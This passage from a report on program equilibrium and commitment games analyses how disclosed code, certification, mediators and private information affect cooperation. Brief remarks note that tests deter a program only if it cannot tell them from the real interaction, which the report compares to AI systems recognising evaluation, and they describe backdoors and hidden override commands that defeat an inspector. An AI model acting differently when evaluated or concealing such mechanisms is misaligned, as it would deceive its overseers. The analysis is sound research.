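The main rule in Kalai and colleagues' model is that a commitment device responds to the other player's device, not to the action it produces. Without this rule, conditional commitments can contradict each other. If one player commits to matching the opponent's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. Nigel Howard avoided such contradictions by building levels of strategies, each responding to the level below. Kalai and colleagues avoid them with a table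 that has a row for each of player 1's devices, a column for each of player 2's, and a pair of actions in every cell. Whatever actions the cells contain, each pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome.

They also want commitment to be voluntary, so each player must be able to play the base game as though no devices existed. This requires a neutral device for every action, which takes that action whatever the opponent picks. The opponent's device may detect that the player has declined to commit, but not which action the player's neutral device will take.

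In the game whose only programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot meet this definition because each takes a fixed action and none of the three programs responds differently to one than to the other. If players can also submit a program that cooperates only with DefectBot, the definition is no longer met, because that program's action depends on which fixed action the opponent has chosen. A program game in which all code can be inspected therefore isn't voluntary in this sense unless players also have the option to play without showing any code.

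For every finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct one voluntary set of devices whose equilibria yield every individually rational payoff, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. This makes their theorem stronger than Tennenholtz's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here, however, players who randomise independently can reach every average payoff that coordinated players can, because *u*₁ and *u*₂ depend separately on the probabilities *x* and *y*.

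### Fight or relinquish

The difference does matter in a game that Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish:

| | Column fights | Column relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Row relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player always does better by fighting, by 2 if the other fights and by 10 if the other relinquishes. Each player's minimax payoff is 2. Both would do better by taking turns at winning the 10, but they can't do this in a game played only once.

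Suppose they use a shared program that tells each of them to fight with probability *q*. Each then gets

2*q*² + 10*q*(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 8*q*²

on average. By this report's own arithmetic, this is largest at *q* = 5/8, where each player gets 3.125. The programs draw independently, so they both fight about 39% of the time and both relinquish about 14% of the time. Only in the remaining 47% does anyone collect the 10.

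The players could do much better if both programs saw the same coin flip. If Row fights on heads and Column fights on tails, someone always gets 10 and each player averages 5. Each program can also be written to fight if the other's text is different, which limits a deviator to 2. Cooper and colleagues study this setting as a "correlated program game", in which every program receives a shared sequence of random numbers and a private one.

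Using a coin toss only to advise the players would not help here. The game theorist Robert Aumann studied advice of this kind, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, who is free to ignore it. In fight-or-relinquish, a player told to relinquish would fight anyway, so (2, 2) is the only equilibrium result. The players need commitment as well as coordination to reach (5, 5), because whoever loses the toss gets 0 and would rather fight.

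Kalai and colleagues show that the players can generate the coin flip themselves. Each player's device contains the number 1 or 2 and the agreed rule that Row fights and Column relinquishes if the numbers match, and the reverse if they don't. Each player chooses 1 or 2 with equal probability. The numbers then match half the time whatever the other player chooses, so neither can improve the odds. Cryptographers and game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. It also avoids the rigged draw in UnequalBot, because the devices themselves contain no randomness and neither player can gain by favouring a number.

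The full theorem extends this to any target. A device now has three parts: a description of the target, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions agree, the devices add their numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. The result determines which pair of actions they take. If either player draws a number uniformly at random, the result is also uniformly random, whatever the other player's number is. If the descriptions disagree, or if either player declined to commit, both take their fallback actions. In equilibrium, each player draws the fallback from the strategy that holds the opponent to the minimax payoff, so neither player gains by changing the description.

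The opponent's device must not be able to react to the number or the fallback. Kalai and colleagues show why using a variant with two styles of fighting, where one player wants to match the other's style and the other wants to avoid a match. A player who fights averages 2 against an opponent who picks a style at random but can get 3 against a known style, so a device that could read the fallback would weaken the punishment. Tennenholtz's programs avoid this problem because they disclose only the probabilities, and the draw happens after the programs are read. But the best equal payoffs in this variant are again 3.125 each under his theorem, compared with 5 under the commitment theorem.

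Kalai and colleagues say this is because Tennenholtz considered only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program. In their own equilibria, players choose among devices at random. Tennenholtz had noted this gap and left mixtures of programs for further study.

Reaching every individually rational payoff exactly usually takes infinitely many devices. Kalai and colleagues prove that for games with rational payoffs, a finite set is enough only if the individually rational payoffs form a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, they form a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (2.67, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 2.67), so no finite set is enough. A finite set can still come as close as anyone likes, so the limitation is small in practice.

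### When players have private information

So far both players have known the whole payoff table. Kalai and colleagues also give an example in which each player knows something the other doesn't and conveys it by choosing a device. A treasure lies in one of three places with equal probability, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is where they live. They can't talk, but each can go to any of the three places. Without devices, they can meet at the treasure at most two thirds of the time.

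Suppose each player now has a stubborn device and a flexible one. The stubborn device always goes to its owner's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third place if both are flexible. Each player picks the stubborn device if the treasure is at their own home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always meet at the treasure.

The players in this example want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Forges, in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013), worked out what commitments can achieve when players may have such a reason. Her players commit after learning their own private information, called their *type*, but before learning anyone else's. The equilibrium payoffs are again those that are feasible and individually rational, but they must also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that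 no type can gain by acting like another. Individual rationality now has to hold for every type, against punishers who don't know which type they are punishing.

A variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma, devised for this report, shows what this rules out. Cooperating still gives the other player 3 and costs player 1 just 1, but it costs player 2 either 1 or 4 with equal probability, and only player 2 knows which. The combined payoff is largest if player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only when the cost is 1. Player 1 would average 0.5 under this plan, compared with 0 from mutual defection. But when player 2's cost is 1, player 2 gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by submitting the device meant for a cost of 4. The plan isn't incentive compatible, so no set of commitments can achieve it.

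The players can remove the incentive to pretend by having player 1's device cooperate only two thirds of the time with the device meant for a cost of 4. Submitting that device would then earn player 2 an average of 2, so a player whose cost is 1 gains nothing by pretending. A player whose cost really is 4 still prefers it to cooperating, which would yield −1. However, this change reduces the combined payoff from 2 to about 1.33 when the cost is 4.

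When everyone knows the payoffs, the folk theorems for commitment games and infinitely repeated games give the same set of payoffs. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* finds that the two sets can differ in a class of games where each player's private information concerns only that player's own payoffs. In those games, commitment can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the repeated game and some that repetition can't.

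*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) removes the incentive compatibility condition by letting devices reveal a player's type in a way that can't be faked. In the example above, player 2 could then prove that the cost was 4, and player 1's device could always cooperate on receiving that proof. The original plan would work, because a player whose cost was 1 couldn't produce the proof.

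Being able to reveal the truth isn't always enough to prevent conflict. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers too little, and country 2 goes to war if its army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors in to see the army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack, so it keeps them out.

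DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices reveal information only to opponents who submitted the agreed devices. Country 2 would admit the inspectors only if country 1's device committed country 1 to a settlement and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 1 submitted anything else, country 2's device would reveal nothing to it and would punish it. With this addition, the players can reach every feasible payoff that gives each type at least its minimax level, including any that are efficient.

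## Does reading the code matter when nobody guarantees that it will run?

Without a guarantee, Row chooses a disclosed text *d*₁ and, separately, a running program *r*₁, and Column chooses *d*₂ and *r*₂. As before, Row's payoff is

*u*₁( *r*₁(*d*₂), *r*₂(*d*₁) ),

and nothing requires *d*₁ to be the text of *r*₁. Call this the uncertified game.

If the base game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, every equilibrium of the uncertified game is mutual defection. Column's action, *r*₂(*d*₁), depends on the text Row shows but not on the program Row runs. Suppose Row's program cooperates with probability *x*. Row can show the same text but run DefectBot instead. Column's program gets the same input, so it acts as before. Row earns one unit more whenever the old program would have cooperated, so Row's average payoff rises by *x*. In equilibrium nobody can gain by switching, so *x* must be 0. The same argument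 applies to Column.

Choosing texts and programs at random doesn't prevent this. A player who randomizes over several pairs of text and program can gain in the same way, by keeping every text and replacing every program with DefectBot.

In equilibrium, players can disclose any text, but the programs they run must defect whatever text they read. If Column's program cooperated after reading some particular text, Row could disclose that text, run DefectBot and get 3. Row gets only 0 in equilibrium, so no such text exists, and Column's program always defects, just as DefectBot does. The same holds for Row's program.

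Consider three of the available strategies. An honest player shows CliqueBot and runs it. A bluffer shows CliqueBot and runs DefectBot. A player who declines shows DefectBot and runs it. Row's payoffs are:

| Row | against an honest player | against a bluffer | against a player who declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **is honest** | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **bluffs** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **declines** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

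Bluffing never does worse than declining, and it does better against an honest player. If both players therefore rule out declining, the four remaining cells are the Prisoner's Dilemma again, with honesty as cooperation and bluffing as defection.

### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result about what happens when players can change their programs unnoticed. In their model, each program receives a belief, which is a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. A *transparency map* τ₂ gives the belief that player 2's program receives for each program that player 1 might submit. This belief identifies player 1's program exactly if every program produces its own, certain belief, and reveals nothing about it if all programs produce the same belief.

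Player 1 has *undetectable deviations* if the following holds for every program π that player 1 might submit, every belief μ that player 1's program might receive, and every action *x*. There is another program ρ such that

1. τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π), so player 2's program cannot tell ρ from π, and
2. ρ takes action *x* when it receives μ.

The definition for player 2 is the same with the roles exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game.

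The proof generalises the switch to DefectBot. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium and take the actions *a*₁ and *a*₂. Let *x* be player 1's best reply to *a*₂. By definition, player 1 could have submitted a program that takes *x* but looks the same to player 2's program, so player 2's program would still have taken *a*₂. In equilibrium this switch can't raise player 1's payoff, so *a*₁ is already as good a reply as *x*. The same reasoning shows that *a*₂ is a best reply to *a*₁, so the two actions are a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Conversely, players can reach every pure Nash equilibrium with programs that ignore what they receive.

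The uncertified game fits this definition if a "program" is the disclosed text together with the code that runs, and the opponent learns only the text. A player who wants to take action *x* keeps the same text and runs code that always takes *x*.

Duclaux and colleagues also point out that deviations are undetectable only if every group of programs that the opponent can't tell apart contains at least one program for each action. Suppose CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot are the only programs. If the disclosed code is certain to run, each program is in a group of its own, and the requirement fails because one program can't take both actions on the same input. Without certification, each of the three texts can accompany any of the three programs, so every group has three members, including one that always cooperates and one that always defects.

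The argument also applies when only one player, say Row, can deviate undetectably. Row's action must still be a best reply, so Row defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Column, whose code is certified, would then get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. So certifying one player's code isn't enough to produce cooperation, however well the other player can read it.

Testing a program instead of reading it has a similar problem. If Column sees only how Row's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Row can change its behaviour on every other input without Column noticing. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter this only if a program can't distinguish them from the real interaction, and they compare this to the problem of AI systems recognising when someone is evaluating them.

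The theorem still allows players to learn something useful from each other's texts. If the base game has several pure Nash equilibria, they all remain equilibria, and what the players show each other may affect which one they reach.

### Secret contracts

Economists had studied a similar problem with human agents. A company can hire a manager to set its prices, and an athlete can hire someone to negotiate. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player to a strategy. The contract then corresponds to the source code, and it matters whether the other side knows its terms.

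In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which players act through agents and everyone knows the agents' contracts. They showed that such contracts can make any efficient outcome the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning the only equilibrium that doesn't rest on a threat someone would not carry out. CliqueBot achieves less, since two DefectBots are also in equilibrium.

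Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that contracts no longer commit the players when outsiders can't observe them, as far as Nash equilibrium outcomes are concerned. This result requires that the principal (the player who hires the agent) and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort, and that everyone knows some contract solves the usual problems of getting an agent to do the job. According to the summary in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002), the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with and without delegation. Secret delegation therefore leaves mutual defection as the only Nash equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can rewrite a secret contract without affecting what the opponent does, much as with uncertified code.

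Koçkesen and Ok then looked for cases in which secret contracts still matter. In their main example, player 1 makes a low or a high offer, which player 2 accepts or rejects. If player 2 accepts a low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. If player 2 accepts a high offer, the amounts are reversed. If player 2 rejects, both get nothing. When the players act for themselves, player 1 offers low and player 2 accepts, because $1 is better than nothing. Player 2 would like to threaten to reject low offers, but would have no reason to follow through.

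Player 2 could instead hire a delegate under a tough contract, which pays only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. If player 1 could read this contract, player 1 would offer high. But suppose player 1 sees only that player 2 has hired a delegate, whose contract could also be a weak one that pays for accepting any offer. A high offer gets player 1 $1 for certain. A low offer gets $5, but only if the contract is weak. Player 1 offers high if the chance of a tough contract is at least 4/5.

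This game has two kinds of equilibrium. In one, player 2 hires nobody and gets $1. In the other, player 2 hires a delegate, the contract is tough with probability at least 4/5, and player 1 offers high. Koçkesen and Ok find the second kind more reasonable, as long as hiring and paying the delegate costs less than $4 in total. Nobody would pay a delegate to accept a low offer they could accept themselves, so player 1 can infer from the hiring that the contract is tough.

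This inference can't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The high offer was already a Nash equilibrium outcome of the bargaining game, although it rested on an empty threat. Koçkesen and Ok's general result requires an outcome of this kind that the delegating player prefers. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no Nash equilibrium better than mutual defection, even in the version where Hume's second farmer sees what the first one did.

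Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe further exceptions to Katz's answer, in which hiring an agent benefits a player even though nobody observes it. They find that the benefit depends on how likely the other side is to observe the delegation, whether the game can repeat, and whether the player gives the agent incentives or instructions. A program resembles an agent with instructions.

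*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) comes closest to the problem that disclosed code may differ from the code that runs. In its model, principals announce contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret. The announcement can still have some effect if the agents have private information about themselves, depending on how the agents' actions affect each other and the principals. This is consistent with the collapse of the uncertified game, because a principal needs the agreement of a better-informed agent to change a contract, while a player can replace the running code alone and without penalty.

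### Choosing between equilibria

The LessWrong commenter claims that there is no point in seeing uncertified code. The collapse proof confirms this for the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but the claim is too strong for games in general.

Source code that nobody guarantees will run is cheap talk, and some economists ask why anyone would tell the truth when talk has no direct effect on payoffs. Farrell and Rabin (1996) answer in *Cheap Talk* that people respond to what they hear, and that a misinformed listener may act in a way that hurts the speaker too. They suggest two tests for a message about what the speaker will do. It is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and not otherwise. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to do what it says once the listener believes it.

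Their simplest example is two colleagues who want to have dinner together at any of three equally good restaurants. If one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the statement passes both tests, so the other has good reason to believe it.

If Row shows Column CliqueBot's source code in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column has no good reason to believe that Row will run it. Row gains 3 if Column cooperates, whichever program Row runs, so Row wants Column to expect CliqueBot even when Row is running something else. And if Column expects CliqueBot, Row gets 1 more by running DefectBot than by running CliqueBot.

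Farrell and Rabin also discuss a stag hunt that passes only one of the tests:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

It is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and another for both to hunt rabbits. If Artemis thinks Calliope will hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag earns Artemis 9*p* on average and hunting rabbits earns her 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*). Stag is the better choice only if *p* is at least 7/8, so hunters who doubt each other even modestly will settle for rabbits.

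"I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag prefers to do the same. But it isn't self-signaling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she would like Calliope to hunt stag. Artemis then has no competition for the rabbits and gets 8 instead of 7. Robert Aumann made this objection in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990). *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes his claim that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

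Source code makes Aumann's point easier to see. Suppose the hunters agree on a program that hunts stag if the other hunter's disclosed text is the same as its own, and hunts rabbits otherwise. An honest hunter shows this program and runs it, a bluffer shows it and hunts rabbits, and a hunter who declines shows some other text and hunts rabbits. The first hunter's payoffs, by this report's own calculation, are:

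| First hunter | against an honest hunter | against a bluffer | against a hunter who declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **is honest** | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| **bluffs** | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| **declines** | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Two honest hunters are in equilibrium because no other program would earn more than 9 against an honest hunter, so each is willing to run the code they disclosed without being forced to. An honest hunter is also protected against a partner who openly declines, since both then hunt rabbits and get 7. But bluffing is never worse than declining, and it earns 8 instead of 7 against an honest hunter. If nobody declines, everyone shows the same text, and the hunters face the original stag hunt again.

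Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talk will still help a good deal in getting both hunters to choose the stag. They grant that ignoring every message is always consistent with equilibrium. In practice, though, people start from what the words ordinarily mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to think that. People also seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

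To see how much honesty this requires, suppose Calliope starts out thinking that Artemis is equally likely to want to hunt stag or rabbits. If everyone who wants to hunt rabbits would bluff, seeing the agreed text leaves the probability that Artemis wants to hunt stag at 1/2, and Calliope hunts rabbits. If six out of seven of them would refuse to bluff, the probability rises to 7/8, just enough for her to hunt stag.

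Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found partial support for both sides. In experiments with simple coordination games, play without communication converged to the worse equilibrium, and communication moved it towards the better one. But its effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile when players strictly preferred one choice by their opponent, as Aumann had argued. In the hunt above, if rabbits were worth 7 whatever the other hunter did, a hunter who planned to hunt rabbits would no longer care what the other chose. Bluffing would then earn no more than declining, so a hunter who showed the agreed text would be easier to believe.

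Schlag and Vida (2015) distinguish talk about future plans from talk about past actions. A disclosed text is closer to talk about past actions, because the code the player runs is already in place when the opponent's program reads the text. Being believed can no longer change that code, so a text can be self-committing only through what the player expected when choosing it.

Uncertified texts can also settle which equilibrium to play when the players prefer different ones. Suppose two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If they go together, the one who prefers that event gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different places, both get 0. Farrell and Rabin note that each could name "odd" or "even", with the pair going to the opera if their choices match and to the fight if they don't. If each picks at random, both average 1.5.

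This is the jointly controlled lottery from the fight-or-relinquish game, but it works here without certified devices because the loser of the draw would still rather go along than spend the evening alone. In fight-or-relinquish, the loser would fight anyway. Farrell and Rabin doubt that ordinary conversation would lead to such a fair arrangement, since each person is more likely to argue for their own favourite.

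### When lying has a price

So far, players have faced no penalty for disclosing false code. Suppose instead that anyone who runs code other than the code they disclosed incurs a penalty *c*, perhaps a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who bluffs against an honest player now gets 3 − *c*, instead of the 2 they would get by being honest too. If *c* is at least 1, two honest CliqueBots are in equilibrium.

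A penalty for lying, unlike a fine for defecting, doesn't affect players who openly submit DefectBot, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large *c* is. In the stag hunt, a penalty above 1 makes bluffing worse than declining against every opponent in the table, so a hunter who shows the agreed text will very probably run it.

Someone has to detect a lie before anyone can punish it, and the disclosed texts can help even if nobody certified them. If both players disclosed CliqueBot and Row defected, Row can't have been running CliqueBot on the text that Column disclosed. Anyone who has both texts and knows what Row did can work this out. Lies are harder to detect with UnequalBot, because player 1's copy is supposed to defect half the time. A single defection is therefore no evidence of a lie, although a long run of them would be.

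In repeated play, players can punish a liar without a separate penalty, since a GRIM player never cooperates again after a defection. Reading uncertified code could still help in the first round by indicating which strategy to expect from the other player.

Farrell and Rabin consider a similar case where one of two competing firms proposes that both cut their output to raise prices. The proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about the future. It isn't self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also profits from its rival's cut until the rival finds out. They add that the proposal would be self-signaling if the punishment left a cheating firm worse off than if the two had never started cooperating. No punishment can do that in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because a player who always defects gets at least 0 in every round.

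Believing the text is therefore still risky for the opponent, but the risk matters less when the game is likely to last longer. Suppose Row discloses GRIM, and Column believes Row will play it with probability *s* and will otherwise always defect. If Column plays GRIM, it earns 2 / (1 − *p*) if Row is sincere and −1 if not, where *p* is now the chance of another round. If Column always defects, it earns 3 if Row is sincere and 0 if not. When *p* is one half, GRIM does at least as well as always defecting if *s* is at least one half. When *p* is 0.9, *s* only has to be at least one eighteenth.

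### Players who know they are copies

Two players might know that they run the same program without having read it, for example because the same company built both. Hofstadter's superrational players would then cooperate for much the same reason as Rapoport's, without needing disclosed code or a certificate. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends superrational reasoning to games that aren't symmetric.

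Fourny lets each player's prediction of the other depend on what the other actually decides, whereas Nash equilibrium holds the other player's choice fixed. He adds that his result requires only that the players believe they predict each other correctly, even if they are wrong. Their payoffs still depend on whether they are right, since a player who cooperates with DefectBot in the mistaken belief that it is a copy gets −1.

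So the players need to know that they are running copies of the same program (*r*₁ = *r*₂). Finding that their disclosed texts are identical (*d*₁ = *d*₂) isn't enough, because both players can disclose CliqueBot while one or both of them are bluffing.

The owners' knowledge of the programs also has to stay accurate if one of them considers a change. Suppose the two programs are identical in the morning and both owners know it, but Row's owner can install DefectBot at noon without Column finding out. Row can then defect undetected, and the players are back in the uncertified game. Cooperation is safe from this only if Row's owner can't make the change or Column's program would detect it and respond. A certificate would have to guarantee one of these two conditions.

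If one owner controls both programs and collects both payoffs, no certificate is needed. The owner gets a total of 4 if both programs cooperate, 2 if only one does and 0 if neither does, so the owner has both cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't arise here because there is only one player, making one decision.

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study players who have separate interests and can't read each other's code. Each player's program receives a number that indicates how different the two programs are, and the players can submit programs that cooperate only if the number is low. With a suitable measure of difference, this makes cooperation an equilibrium, even if the number is somewhat noisy. But if the number is the same whatever the players submit, the equilibria are exactly those of the base game.

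The similarity number helps only because it changes when a player submits a different program and because the players can trust it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a mediator might supply it, or that the agents might see that they came from the same code base. A mediator who truthfully reports that two running programs are alike assures the players that the report describes the programs that will run, without revealing any of their code.

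## What must a trusted third party guarantee?

A trusted third party has to make sure that Row's action really is *p*₁(*p*₂), the output of Row's program when it reads Column's, and likewise for Column. "The disclosed code is the running code" is a good short description of the guarantee, but a player can comply with it to the letter and still cheat. Spelled out, the guarantee has six parts:

1. The program that runs for a player has the same text that the opponent's program reads.
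2. Both sides interpret this text in the same way.
3. No other program, and no later command, acts for the player instead.
4. Nobody revises a program after reading the opponent's.
5. Every program produces an action, or a rule agreed in advance supplies one.
6. The player takes the action that the program outputs.

### From text to machine

A compiler must translate CliqueBot's source text into a binary, the list of machine instructions that the processor carries out. A player who submits CliqueBot's text with DefectBot's binary gets 3 against an opponent who runs CliqueBot, so the third party must also check that the binary came from the text. It can recompile the text with the same tools and compare the binaries. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) describes an alternative in which whoever compiled the program proves that a specific compiler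 produced the binary from the text.

A correct binary can still behave wrongly on an unusual machine. In the 2009 argument over program games, one participant imagined two machines on which instruction number 04 has opposite meanings, "if these are equal" on one and "if these are not equal" on the other. Suppose both players submit CliqueBot and Row arranges to run it on a machine that reverses the comparison. Both programs compare identical texts, but Column's cooperates while Row's defects, and Row gets 3. A third party could truthfully confirm that Row's machine holds CliqueBot's code without ruling out this defection.

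Tennenholtz avoids this problem by having the players agree on a language and run their programs on one computer. He adds that a machine with *k* binary digits can represent probabilities only to within 2⁻ᵏ, which can matter when an equilibrium gives a player no more than it could get by defecting. In the agreement where player 2 always cooperates and player 1 cooperates one third of the time, player 2 averages exactly 0. With eight binary digits, the closest value to one third is 85/256. By this report's arithmetic, player 2 would then average 3 × 85/256 − 1 = −1/256, and would do better submitting DefectBot. At 86/256, player 2 averages 2/256 and has no reason to leave the agreement. The players therefore have to know how the machine rounds, as well as what the words of the program mean.

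The third party must also guarantee that the program it examines is the one that acts in the game. Row could own two computers, show the third party the one that runs CliqueBot, and connect the other to the game. Row could also put CliqueBot inside a larger program that waits for its answer, discards it and defects, or add a hidden command for taking control at the last moment. Each trick gives Row a payoff of 3 even though a genuine copy of CliqueBot is running. Another participant in the 2009 argument warned that parts that look innocent separately can form a backdoor together, so an inspector would need to see the whole system.

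### Revisions and stalling

If Row can change its program after Column's program has read it, Row can show CliqueBot and then replace it with DefectBot. It's less obvious why Row shouldn't be allowed to revise earlier, after reading Column's program but before Column's program reads Row's. Column's program would still read the program that Row runs, and if Column submitted CliqueBot, Row's best reply would still be an exact copy.

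But Column can take advantage of Row's freedom to revise. Suppose Column submits a program that cooperates 40% of the time if Row's text is CooperateBot, and defects against every other text. Row works out that CooperateBot would average 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, while any other program would get at most 0. Row switches to CooperateBot, and Column averages 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. Column therefore does better with this program than with CliqueBot, and Row would have been better off without the right to revise.

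So the third party should collect both programs before it shows either. Kalai and colleagues describe a contract that depends on this secrecy. Two players use the lottery from fight-or-relinquish to decide who gets something they can't divide, such as custody of a child. Each puts a number in a sealed envelope, and the winner's payoff is 3 and the loser's is 2. If whoever holds the envelopes lets player 2 see player 1's number before choosing, player 2 can always pick a winning number.

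Programs that never finish cause a different problem. An imitator, for example, runs the opponent's program on the imitator's own text and copies the resulting action. When two imitators meet, each runs the other, which runs it in turn, and so on forever, so neither acts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop, so the third party can't just reject those that won't. It can instead limit the number of steps each program may run and assign a default action to any program that reaches the limit without choosing one.

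The choice of default then matters. Two imitators get 0 each if the default is to defect and 2 each if it is to cooperate. But a program suggested in the 2009 argument can exploit imitators that cooperate by default, by taking exactly the permitted number of steps to reach its decision. An imitator uses up all its own steps running this program, has none left to copy the result, and so cooperates. If the slow program defects, its owner gets 3. Someone replied at the time that a program in the imitator's position should defect, which amounts to choosing the other default. CliqueBot avoids this problem because it compares the texts without running the opponent's program.

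The penalty that Tennenholtz sets for faulty programs also needs somebody who can impose it, which takes more power than comparing two files.

### Running a program and carrying out its choice

Tennenholtz remarks that the computer running the programs need not carry out their choices, which leaves room for another deviation. In his disk-sharing example, the computer might find that both programs select "share" and then leave each programmer to open their own disk. If Row can keep its disk closed, its program's output is only a recommendation. Column's program has already chosen, so Row can defect without changing that choice and gain 1. Column can do the same, and if both defect, both end up with 0.

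His remark therefore separates two jobs, both of which are necessary. The computer identifies the actions, and he assumes in his payoff formula that someone carries them out.

A trusted third party can fill any of four roles. A certifier confirms which program will act for each player. An executor runs the programs and carries out the actions they select. A mediator chooses actions for players who ask it to. An enforcer makes players keep their commitments, by blocking other actions or penalizing them enough to deter players. One institution can fill several of these roles. Tennenholtz's computer certifies the programs because it compares and runs them itself, and it is also an executor if it controls the disks.

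Writers in this field use the word "mediator" in different ways. In *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015), the mediator lets players commit to actions if they wish and then holds them to those commitments, so it is an enforcer in the terms used here. In Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, a mediator can't enforce anything, and players may let it decide for them or play for themselves.

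### Mediated equilibrium

That second kind of mediator comes from work by Monderer and Tennenholtz. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) restates the definition. Each player may send the mediator a message from a finite list or send nothing. For every possible group of senders, the mediator has a rule that selects actions for the whole group, possibly at random and in a coordinated way. In a mediated equilibrium, every player uses the mediator and none gains by withdrawing. Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that one message, "play for me", is always enough.

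In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator cooperates for both players if both sign up. If only one signs up, it defects for that player. With the payoffs used here, the mediated game is:

| | Cooperate alone | Defect alone | Use the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate alone** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect alone** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Use the mediator** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This table is the same as the one for the game with CooperateBot, DefectBot and CliqueBot. Signing up has the same effect as submitting CliqueBot, and both players signing up is an equilibrium for the same reason.

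The players get this result without reading each other's code, and they don't need to have code at all. They must trust the mediator to follow its published rule, and they must know that a player who signs up can't still act alone. Ivanov and colleagues stress that nobody can pretend to commit and then deviate, because the mediator makes the move for them. A mediator that only gives advice can't prevent deviation, and players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would ignore its advice to cooperate.

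Tennenholtz allows that the computer in a program game could count as a mediator, but points out that in such a game the players' own programs do the reasoning about one another. A certifier lets each player write any conditions into their program, while a mediator offers one set of conditions that each player can accept or decline. But a mediator can coordinate random choices for everyone it represents, and it can respond differently depending on which players decline. The shared program behind Tennenholtz's folk theorem punishes a single deviator but doesn't guard against two players who change their programs together.

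Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in such groups. Tennenholtz reports that in a symmetric game with *n* players, if *k*! (the product of the whole numbers up to *k*) divides *n*, a mediator can achieve the largest possible total payoff in an equilibrium where no group of *k* or fewer players can all gain by deviating together. He offers the example of the Israeli parliament, which has 5! = 120 members. Because members can't hand over their votes, he suggests that they would have to commit to following the mediator's algorithm instead, a commitment that would need an enforcer.

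A mediator's goals can also lead players to reject it. Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators together with learning agents in variants of the Prisoner's Dilemma and in public goods games. When they trained the mediator only to maximize total payoff, agents sometimes refused to use it, either because its goal conflicted with theirs or to exploit those that had signed up. Adding constraints that made signing up worthwhile for each agent solved this problem. The mediator also had more power when agents had to commit for several steps at a time.

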